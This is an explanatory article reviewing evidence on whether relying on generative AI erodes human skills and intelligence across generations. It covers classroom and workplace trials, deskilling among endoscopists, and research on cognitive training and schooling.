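# Could reliance on AI lower human intelligence over generations, and would a wider gap with AI make people less safe?

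## The argument and the terms it depends on

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT write essays, solve problems and give advice that people used to work out for themselves. Some psychologists worry that people who hand over this work will lose the abilities they no longer practice. In a longer-term version of this worry, children learn less than their parents did, average intelligence falls, AI systems keep improving, and the gap between people and AI widens. Some people think a wider gap would be more dangerous for humans, while others think it would be less dangerous, reasoning that a far superior AI would have nothing to fear from people.

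### An old worry

The complaint is much older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates tells a story in which the inventor Theuth presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that writing will make its users forgetful "because they will not practice their memory", and that they will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions and only repeats itself. That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot, which does answer questions, but the one about practice is probably more serious for chatbots than for books, since the reader of a book still has to work out what follows from it.

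Nicholas Carr, a technology writer, moved the worry from memory to concentration in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008). He reported that his attention now drifted after two or three pages of a book. He also cited a study of computer logs from two research websites, whose visitors typically read a page or two of a source before leaving it. The logs record how people behave on websites and don't show that anyone had lost the ability to read a book. Carr acknowledged that anecdotes don't prove much and that the long-term experiments were still to come. He thought Socrates had been right about the effects of writing but shortsighted about its benefits.

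In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (2024), the Cornell psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote that the greatest worry about generative AI is not that it may compromise creativity or intelligence "but that it already has". The essay rests on the principle of "use it or lose it". Its examples include the rusty long division of Sternberg's own children and a steep fall in foreign-language enrollment between 2016 and 2021. These examples don't measure intelligence, and the enrollment figures end before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Sternberg is more convincing on why a loss might go unnoticed. People who use calculators don't miss the arithmetic they no longer do, and people who leave creative work to AI may not miss that either.

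The position paper *AI as Part of Self* (2026) gives the standard reply that classic studies of how people think with tools often found mental work reorganized and more specialized, without any general decline. On this view, the danger is delegating without any structure that keeps the user learning and judging. The precedent is reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles the earlier tools. Time (2026) noted that notebooks took over memory, calculators computation and maps navigation, but AI can also take over summarizing, analyzing, having ideas and making decisions. Evan Risko, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, told the magazine that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

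### The argument in seven steps

Laid out in full, the argument has these premises:

1. People hand much of their thinking to AI.
2. They practice less, so their skills decline, or they never acquire the skills at all.
3. Losing those skills makes people less intelligent.
4. AI also takes over jobs, which removes further practice and much of the reason to learn.
5. The losses pass to the next generation.
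6. AI improves while people decline, so the gap between them widens from both ends.
7. A wider gap puts people in more danger. (The rival premise is that it puts them in less.)

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Job loss could deprive people of practice even if they never used a chatbot at home. The gap will widen if AI improves quickly, whether or not human intelligence declines. And even if losing skills doesn't lower intelligence, a weaker argument still holds, because people who can no longer do a task may be poor at checking an AI that does it.

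No single work appears to set out the whole argument, and its parts come from separate literatures. The closest match is *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025), which discusses reliance on AI, falling IQ scores (which it notes began before AI was in wide use) and a growing gap between human and AI intelligence. "At an IQ of 200, we remain competitors," El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write. "At 1000, we become invisible." They see this invisibility as a danger because they expect an indifferent AI to treat people as negligible while it pursues its own goals, though someone who thinks a wider gap is safer could take it as good news. Their argument doesn't include job loss or explain how a decline would pass from parents to children.

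Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people will outsource decisions to AI, lose their work, and then lose the skills of deciding and thinking critically. The essay draws on Kunst's study of wages and employment in over 160 countries, which linked the loss of craft skills in manufacturing to the disappearance of the jobs where workers had learned them. Krook's conclusion is about autonomy, though, not intelligence across generations. The essay also assumes that AI acts in humanity's best interests, so the harm it describes doesn't come from hostile or careless machines.

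Another step in the argument comes from an experimental psychology paper. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) connects the loss of skill and motivation to "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as society comes to depend on AI. Sternberg describes a cartoon in which one robot announces a takeover and another, looking at young people absorbed in their phones, thinks the robots needn't bother. This is close to the idea that a diminished humanity is no threat, but Sternberg uses the cartoon to make a different point, that the takeover has already happened.

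### What the terms mean

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, gives the everyday example of a shopping list. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, told Frankel that a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home is worse off than one who had planned to remember the items. The same shopper does better with the list in hand. Anyone making a claim about offloading therefore has to specify whether they mean performance with the tool or unaided ability, which is what a person can do once the tool is gone.

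A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task. A basic cognitive ability is a general capacity on which many skills draw. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) built their review of AI and offloading around this distinction. PsyPost, a psychology news site, gave algebra and flying a plane as examples of skills, and attention and working memory (which holds a phone number in mind while someone dials it) as examples of basic abilities. Cash and colleagues note that people who train on a cognitive task generally get better at that task without the broad improvement that a change in basic ability should bring. If practicing one task doesn't raise basic abilities, it isn't obvious that giving it up would lower them.

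Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI deskilling and addiction, argues that handing work to a tool need not cause deskilling, since adults who already know arithmetic lose little or nothing by using a calculator. A child who gets a calculator before learning to multiply, however, has no skill to fall back on. For adults who hand tasks to generative AI, *Brainrot* predicts a partial and gradual loss of skill as they practice less.

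IQ is a score on a scale that test publishers set so that a reference sample averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Someone one standard deviation above that average scores 115, ahead of about 84 percent of the sample. Unlike height, an IQ is therefore a position relative to other people rather than an amount. Publishers reset the average to 100 when they revise a test, so if a whole generation got worse by the same amount, its average on the new version would still be 100. To see a change, researchers have to compare how different generations do on the same test. Such comparisons revealed the Flynn effect, a rise of about three points a decade during the twentieth century, and later a reversal in several countries.

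The same feature makes IQ a poor measure for machines. The score of 1000 that El Louadi and Ben Romdhane imagine would lie 60 standard deviations above the human average, and no sample of people could make that score meaningful. It's more useful to describe the capability gap by what people and machines can each do, and to state whether the people have help from AI. A clerk who can translate a contract only with AI is close to the machine in aided ability but far behind it in unaided ability.

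People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is more likely than average to be quick at copying a design with colored blocks. The general factor, or *g*, is the statistical factor behind this pattern. IQ can change without *g* changing. If schools stopped teaching mental arithmetic, scores on an arithmetic subtest would drop and lower the total IQ a little, but whatever the subtests have in common might not change.

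Psychologists also divide intelligence into two broad kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems with little help from prior knowledge, such as choosing the shape that completes an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallized intelligence is knowledge and skill gained through learning, such as knowing what "ledger" means. Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction, proposed that people build crystallized intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. AI could plausibly interfere with that process, since a student who gets answers from a chatbot may learn less while still reasoning as well as before.

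Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) expressed this idea as equations in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Two slowly changing variables represent fluid and crystallized intelligence, and a fast-changing one represents machine capability, which alters how each human ability sustains itself and contributes to the other. In these equations, under some settings, weakening the contribution of fluid reasoning to knowledge removes the stable state in which both abilities remain above zero. The model also allows for AI that improves human thinking, and Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible AI-caused decline an open empirical question.

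### Age, date of testing and birth cohort

A birth cohort is the people born in a given year or span of years, such as everyone born in 2001. Claims about generations are claims about cohorts, and they are easy to get wrong because age and the date of testing can produce the same numbers. Suppose researchers give the same reasoning test to two age groups, twenty years apart, and get these (invented) average scores:

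| | Tested in 2006 | Tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | 50 (born 1981) | 47 (born 2001) |
| Age 45 | 48 (born 1961) | 45 (born 1981) |

One explanation for the four numbers is that twenty years of aging lowers a score by 2 points, and that something lowered everyone's score by 3 points between 2006 and 2026. The numbers fit equally well if twenty years of aging lowers a score by 5 points, nothing lowered everyone's score between the two dates, and each cohort scores 3 points below the one born twenty years earlier when tested at the same age. Under the first explanation, AI is a possible cause, but so is anything else that reached all adults in those years, including a change in how hard people try on tests. Under the second, the decline was already under way among people who grew up long before chatbots.

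The ambiguity arises because birth year equals the year of testing minus age, which means none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. Testing more people wouldn't resolve this, so researchers need an outside assumption, such as an independent estimate of how aging affects test scores.

People improve on tests they have taken before, which also complicates studies that follow the same people for years. Children who take the same IQ test twice usually gain five or six points. Jolakoski and colleagues cite simulations by Hoffman and colleagues in which a statistical model that left out cohort differences found a practice gain even though none existed.

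### Three claims that people run together

"AI is making us less intelligent" can mean that a person gets worse at a task. A bookkeeper who lets software reconcile the accounts for five years may be slow and make mistakes when the software fails. Researchers can test this directly by taking the tool away, and the bookkeeper can probably relearn much of the lost skill.

It can also mean that one cohort scores lower than the previous one did at the same age. This can happen without any individual losing anything, because the younger people may never have learned what the older ones knew. Sternberg gives the example of hunting and gathering skills, which parents and teachers stopped passing on once they mattered less for survival. Better teaching could reverse such a fall within a generation. The example is also a reason not to infer lower intelligence from lost skills alone, since few people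 in industrial societies can forage and nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

The most drastic reading is that a population's inherited potential changes, meaning that gene variants that favor cognitive development become rarer. The bookkeeper who forgets how to reconcile accounts still passes on the same genes. Selection would make the variants rarer only if people who carry them had fewer children than people who don't, and a large change would normally take many generations. The seven-step argument requires only a fall from one cohort to the next, but an experiment in which adults do worse after a few weeks with a chatbot can't establish that by itself.

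## What using AI does to skill and effort

To test whether people lose skills when they hand work to AI, researchers give one group AI help and another group none, then compare how well both groups do without it.

### Why a loss of practice is hard to see

People learn to add fractions by working through problems themselves. The usual explanation, which *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) takes from learning science, is that lasting learning depends on effort, including working out each step of a solution. A chatbot that supplies the solution removes that effort. The paper describes a similar pattern in older tutoring software, where learners who kept requesting hints until the program revealed the answer tended to learn less. But weaker students may have asked for more hints, so the pattern doesn't prove that the hints reduced learning.

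*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites research showing that practice questions improve performance much more than the same time spent studying, and that they also help students take in new material. Homework is this kind of practice, so a student who lets AI do Monday's exercises may also learn less from Tuesday's lesson.

The loss of skill is nearly invisible while the AI is available, because performance usually goes up. In the Chinese schools that Strömberg and colleagues studied, better homework normally predicted better exam results, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. A teacher who looked only at the homework would have missed the problem. Students misjudge their progress too. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, reported that high-school students who used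 AI in an experiment in Turkey were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers.

Most of the experiments involve students or people facing an unfamiliar task, so they test whether AI stops people from learning a skill. Only a few studies involve people who already had the skill and might have lost it. None of them measures basic cognitive abilities.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

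Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, the AI group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave the group three more problems. A control group did all 15 problems alone. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution when they got a problem wrong, and they could skip any problem.

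The second experiment repeated this with some repairs to the design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. These are the results on the final three problems, when nobody had AI:

| | Correct | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: AI group | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Fractions, first experiment: control group | 74% | 15% | 11% |
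| Fractions, second experiment: AI group | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Fractions, second experiment: control group | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading: AI group | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Reading: control group | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues report the correct and skipped answers, so the wrong answers can be calculated by subtraction. In each experiment, about half of the AI group's shortfall came from wrong answers and half from skipping problems. The difference matters because someone who skips a problem may still know how to do it.

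The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. AI users who couldn't do fractions could solve three by copying from the AI, an option the control group didn't have. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of 163 controls but only 6 of 191 AI users, leaving fewer weak students in the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone attempted before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment also had a pretest, with one question, and found a 13-point gap.

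How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about as many as the control group. The few who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 percent. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison may not be causal. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and the non-users beat even the control group, which suggests that they were better at fractions, or more determined, from the start. The pretest showed no significant difference between these groups, but it had only three easy problems and could well have missed one.

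The AI group probably missed a dozen rounds of practice with corrections and then found unaided work a chore. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. They didn't retest anyone later, so the effect could have worn off within hours. The stakes were also low, since pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for skipping.

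### Four lessons in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AI in real classrooms. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study used random assignment and covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practiced with a chatbot that would give them the answer, others with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI.

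According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the answer-giving chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a test. The tutor group, whose chatbot withheld answers, solved 127 percent more practice problems and scored about the same on the test as students who had practiced alone. Withholding answers prevented the harm, but the students' better practice results didn't lead to more learning.

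The 17 percent loss is a share of the average score. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the same loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 42nd percentile. This is one of the better-designed studies, with a large sample and ordinary school material, but Strömberg and colleagues point out that students took the test in the same 90-minute session as the practice. The study therefore can't show whether they caught up by the end of term.

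### Weeks later

In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui randomly assigned business undergraduates at a Brazilian university to study AI concepts with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group could use it as they liked. On a surprise test 45 days later, they got 57.5 percent of the answers right and the other group got 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. This follow-up was the longest of the randomized trials discussed here.

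The trial's result is clean, but people have read too much into it. The blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) disputes a social-media claim that the damage "doesn't reverse". The blogger accepts the trial but notes that it covered one kind of student, one subject and one style of use. A gap after 45 days could also mean that the ChatGPT group learned less, or learned as much but forgot faster. In either case, they might still be able to make up the difference with a few hours of study.

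Adults learning for their jobs show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Contractor and Reyes report that the engineers who had the assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. A blog review, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that Shen and Tamkin keep returning to the question of productivity, which their study can't answer. The test also can't show how the engineers would do after a year on the job, when they would have met the library's problems many times.

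Using AI might also change how much people learn compared with using another tool, such as a search engine. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. They randomly assigned participants to use either ChatGPT or Google Search with its AI summaries switched off. The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially on questions that required judgment, such as evaluating two meal plans. Participants' diaries suggest that this was partly because people using Google had to decide which pages to open and trust, whereas ChatGPT made much of that selection for them. ChatGPT also tended to provide finished products, such as meal plans, rather than teach the principles behind them.

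Both groups in that experiment offloaded part of the work, so it doesn't compare either tool with using no tool. It also covers only one topic, and a person who wants to eat better may be content with the meal plan.

### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied students who chose their own AI tools, rather than being given one by researchers in a trial. They had 30 months of data on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, including monthly closed-book exams, homework scores and the time each assignment took. In a June 2025 survey, around 80 percent of the students said they used generative AI, up from almost none in 2022.

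Students started using AI at different times, which let the researchers estimate its effect. For a student who started in October 2024, they compared the change in that student's scores since September with the change over the same period among students who never started. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel if nobody had used AI, though one group could score higher than the other. Before the AI users started, the two groups had nearly identical scores that changed in the same way.

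After about six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18 percent, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 percent.

That 20 percent drop is relative to the average score of students not yet using AI. If that average were 70 marks, the loss would be 14 marks. Strömberg and colleagues also express the same drop as 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to below about 92 percent of it. This figure is so large partly because they averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. A student's good and bad subjects tend to cancel out, so the averages vary less between students than scores in a single subject do, and the same drop in marks equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22 percent, or 0.84 standard deviations.

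Strömberg and colleagues argue that their results are similar in size to those from Turkey, where scores fell by 17 percent. The percentages are similar, but in standard deviations their loss of 0.84 in mathematics is more than four times the 0.19 in the Turkish experiment. Students who outsource homework for months should lose more than students who do it for one lesson, but the Turkish experiment still supports their finding less strongly than the percentages suggest.

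The widely reported falls in entrance-exam scores, 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college, apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more. The average fall among all AI users was about 7 percent. An entrance exam covers several years of material, much of which recent adopters had learned before they started using AI, so a slower decline makes sense. The evidence here is weaker because few students used AI before 2024, which makes the two-year group small and unusual, and because the researchers couldn't check whether its entrance-exam scores had been moving in parallel with non-users' scores.

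#### Homework without the work

The losses were concentrated among students who seem to have had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81 percent of AI users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest students without AI. These students got excellent homework scores and very poor exam scores. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them.

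One reading of the Chinese results is that AI doesn't harm learning as long as students put in the time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about those results, rejects this because hardly any AI users do. Strömberg told the essayist that only 20 of them had ever averaged 75 minutes or more on homework, each in a single month. Both points can be true, since AI may allow good study habits and still make them rare. Students also weren't randomly assigned to work slowly or quickly, so the comparison can't show that making the fast ones slow down would restore their scores.

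The time saved was also surprisingly small, at two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of total study time, while exam scores fell 20 percent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the same students outsourced other schoolwork too, and got less out of lessons because they hadn't practiced. Those are reasonable guesses, but the data don't include weekday homework or what students did in class.

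#### Could something else have caused the fall?

Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls the effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and suggests that parents' absence could lead to both AI use and lower grades. Many Chinese parents leave their children behind when they move away for work, and those children's grades suffer. If those children also turn to AI for help, the damage from their parents' absence will look like an effect of AI.

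Strömberg and colleagues answer the strongest version of this objection well. If family upheavals or sudden losses of interest often cut scores by 20 percent within six months, students who didn't use AI should have had such falls too, particularly in 2022 and 2023, when almost nobody used it. Across the whole period, they found only five non-users whose scores fell that much. As Demombynes concludes, other shocks may explain a small part of the effect but can't explain most of it.

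Exam scores fell by 5 percent among students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30 percent among those who used it for five hours or more. They fell more for younger students than for older ones, and more for students who were in the top third before they started using AI than for those in the bottom third. All of these results depend on students' own reports of when they started and how much they used it.

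The effect also shrank over time. Students who had used AI for five months scored about 25 percent lower in early 2023 and about 16 percent lower in June 2025. The effect shrank by about as much when the researchers followed a fixed group of early users, so differences between early and later users don't fully explain the change. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were adapting. That makes it risky to project the losses of the first few years onto a whole generation.

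### Doctors who already had the skill

Experienced doctors provide a better test of whether people lose skills they once had. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, comparing those from before its introduction with those from after the doctors had begun using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures, and that the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

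Doctors who wait for the software to point something out may well search less carefully when it's off. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, so it would also fall if the later patients were younger or healthier, and it could fall if clinics got busier and doctors hurried. Clinics with the software may also have used it more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change who was left in the group without it. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped separate these causes, because a fall among them too would have pointed to something other than the software. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

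Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026). In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and then fell to 36.3 percent without it, and after adjusting for differences between patients the researchers found no significant change between the two phases without AI.

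The Norwegian study also wasn't randomized; it compared the doctors with themselves. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from about 28 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The experienced group also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may hardly have relied on it, in which case they would have lost little practice. Together, the two studies don't settle whether AI makes good endoscopists worse.

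### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known studies, but it is among the least informative about lasting loss of skill. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Only 18 people took part in the last session. According to a summary by Strömberg and colleagues, ChatGPT users had more trouble recalling their own arguments and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing. The memory result is unsurprising, since people who let ChatGPT write an essay didn't come up with all of its arguments. Less brain activity is also to be expected when software does part of a task, and it isn't evidence of damage that remains afterward.

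Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Relying on AI could lower critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking critically may also be more drawn to AI. Age or education could also affect both AI use and critical thinking. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, however many people take part.

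### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result from most of the trials above. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and their essays were somewhat clearer and more relevant. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

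Some of the first gain came from cheating, which proctors and students reported more often in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain. The rest seems to come from how students spent their time. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by their chat logs. About half had used AI to support their own work, and about a third had mainly let it do the work. Students who had let AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but this advantage was gone a week later. The others kept most of their gains on the tests. These estimates are rough because each group had so few students. As in the fraction experiments, students chose how to use the AI, so some of the difference may be due to the students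 themselves rather than how they used it.

This result can be reconciled with the Chinese one. The Middlebury students sat in a supervised room with a fixed task and little else to do, and AI didn't change how long they worked. At home, a student who finishes early can do something else. Contractor and Reyes interpret their estimate as the effect of AI on learning per unit of time, not as a prediction that students will learn more overall. AI could make each hour of study more productive and still reduce total learning if students study for far fewer hours.

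Their result isn't unusual, either. Contractor and Reyes set it alongside 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments, and the average effect of AI was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains often came from AI used as a coach, such as a tutor built around the course textbook (0.34 standard deviations) or chatbot practice in class under a teacher's guidance (0.21 to 0.26). The average shows that using AI doesn't have to make people learn less, but it covers tools too different to predict what a teenager with an ordinary chatbot will learn.

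Other favorable evidence is weaker. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomized trials, found that students who used chatbots as personal learning aids scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests, based on 12 trials with 955 participants. The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low and calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a large loss to a very large gain. A Nature Portfolio journal has retracted a much-cited 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which had found that ChatGPT improved learning (404 Media, *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*). The retraction notice, dated April 22, 2026 (Computing, *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*), cites discrepancies in the analysis.

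#### Designs that keep the user working

One remedy is a tutor that withholds the answer, like the one in the Turkish experiment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions. Another design makes students attempt a problem before the AI helps. Maier and colleagues review two drawbacks of restricting the AI. Weaker students can lose motivation when they can't get an answer, and may come to depend on the tutor even more. Students who find the tutor tiresome can also open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

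Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available but tried to discourage people from asking for them. In a preregistered experiment, 704 people practiced fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skill, with a prompt to think about whether they understood the method. Others earned ten points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole solution.

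The points made no detectable difference. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of success on an unaided test by about half. That's a large effect for a few sentences on a screen, and it suggests that some people offload work because they don't notice what they are giving up. But the participants had signed up for an experiment and had only one set of fraction exercises to do. A student who sees the same warning every evening, with other assignments due the next day, may start to ignore it.

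## Whether losing skills lowers intelligence

A student who lets a chatbot do their algebra homework ends up worse at algebra. Whether the student is also less intelligent depends partly on what counts as intelligence. Crystallized intelligence consists of learned knowledge and skill, so losing enough skills lowers it by definition. It's harder to say whether losing skills also lowers basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory, or the general factor of intelligence. If it doesn't, someone who never learned algebra can still learn it later about as easily as anyone else, but if it does, they will probably find most other subjects harder too.

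### Why basic abilities might hold up

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect skills to decay without practice but think basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main evidence comes from attempts to improve those abilities through brain training.

A typical brain-training exercise shows a series of letters and asks the trainee to respond whenever the current letter matches the one two places back. People who practice this get better at it, and usually also at the version that goes three places back. Psychologists call improvement on a similar task near transfer. Companies that sell brain training hope for far transfer, in which the same practice would raise scores on a very different task, such as an IQ test.

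Cash and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who concluded that training doesn't improve general cognition. Gobet and Sala (2022) summarize the numbers behind that conclusion in *Cognitive Training*. They pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, with almost 22,000 participants who had trained on memory exercises, video games, music, chess and other activities. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the training, averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or just under 2 IQ points. The average fell to zero when they corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies in which the comparison group also did an activity, so that both groups had reason to expect an improvement. No kind of training did noticeably better than the rest.

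*Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change* (von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues, 2022) reports substantial evidence that training improves efficiency, which is how well a person uses their mental resources, but little evidence that it increases capacity, which is the total resources they have. The paper compares this distinction to weightlifting, where a trainee can lift more either by building muscle (capacity) or by learning to use leverage (efficiency).

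### Whether the argument works in reverse

Disuse could lower an ability even if training can't raise it. Extra vitamin C does little for someone who already eats plenty of fruit, but a person who gets none will develop scurvy. The volunteers in training studies were already using their working memory all day, and the training added only a little more. Many programs have 10 to 20 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes each, or 3 to 20 hours in total. Students in the Chinese study described earlier saved two to three hours a week on homework by using AI. Over ten years, they would lose roughly a thousand hours of practice.

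The individual training studies are also small. According to von Bastian and colleagues, groups in these studies typically have no more than 30 people, which gives a study only about an even chance of detecting a gain as large as 7.5 IQ points. Pooling many studies largely solves this problem, but it can't show what much longer training would do. A few trials have run to hundreds of sessions. Von Bastian and colleagues cite one by Schmiedek and colleagues (2010). According to its title, a hundred days of training enhanced "broad cognitive abilities in adulthood". This is one result against many, but long trials are more relevant to years of AI use than short ones.

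There is also good reason to doubt that relying on AI would leave working memory unused. Someone who stops doing algebra still uses it to follow conversations, cook dinner and keep track of a video game. If everyday activities are enough to maintain a basic ability like this, giving up algebra might not affect it.

Disuse could also make people think less efficiently without reducing their capacity. A student who rarely works through long problems may forget to write down intermediate results or check whether an answer is plausible. They would do worse on many kinds of task, including some on an IQ test, but could probably recover by relearning those habits.

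Researchers still dispute whether capacity is fixed. Zhang and Sauce, who criticized the 2022 review, pointed to changes in dopamine receptors in trained mice and suggested that schooling and poverty may affect capacity in people. In *Reply to ‘Efficiency and capacity mechanisms can coexist in cognitive training’*, von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues (2023) answered that this evidence doesn't clearly show a change in capacity. But they noted that working-memory studies almost always record only overall performance, which a change in either capacity or efficiency could affect. The case for resilience therefore rests on a lack of convincing evidence that capacity changes, and the field's usual measurements couldn't identify such a change very well.

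### What schooling does to IQ

Cash and colleagues acknowledge schooling as one exception to the resilience of basic abilities. More intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education can't show whether education made them more intelligent. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) is a meta-analysis of studies that use three ways around this problem, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people.

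| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of education | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar childhood test scores who went on to get different amounts of education | 1.2 | The childhood test only partly captures how they differed beforehand |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 | The law changes schooling only for those who would have left early |
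| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | No study has followed the gain into adulthood |

Changes in schooling laws provide the most useful evidence, because politicians decided who got more schooling and the adults in these studies took their tests years later. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities introduced the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared the IQ scores of young men entering military service and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points. Across all the studies of this kind, people tested in their seventies had gained at least as much as people tested at 18.

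The cutoff-date studies gave the largest estimate, but part of it comes from tests of what children had just learned in class. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests.

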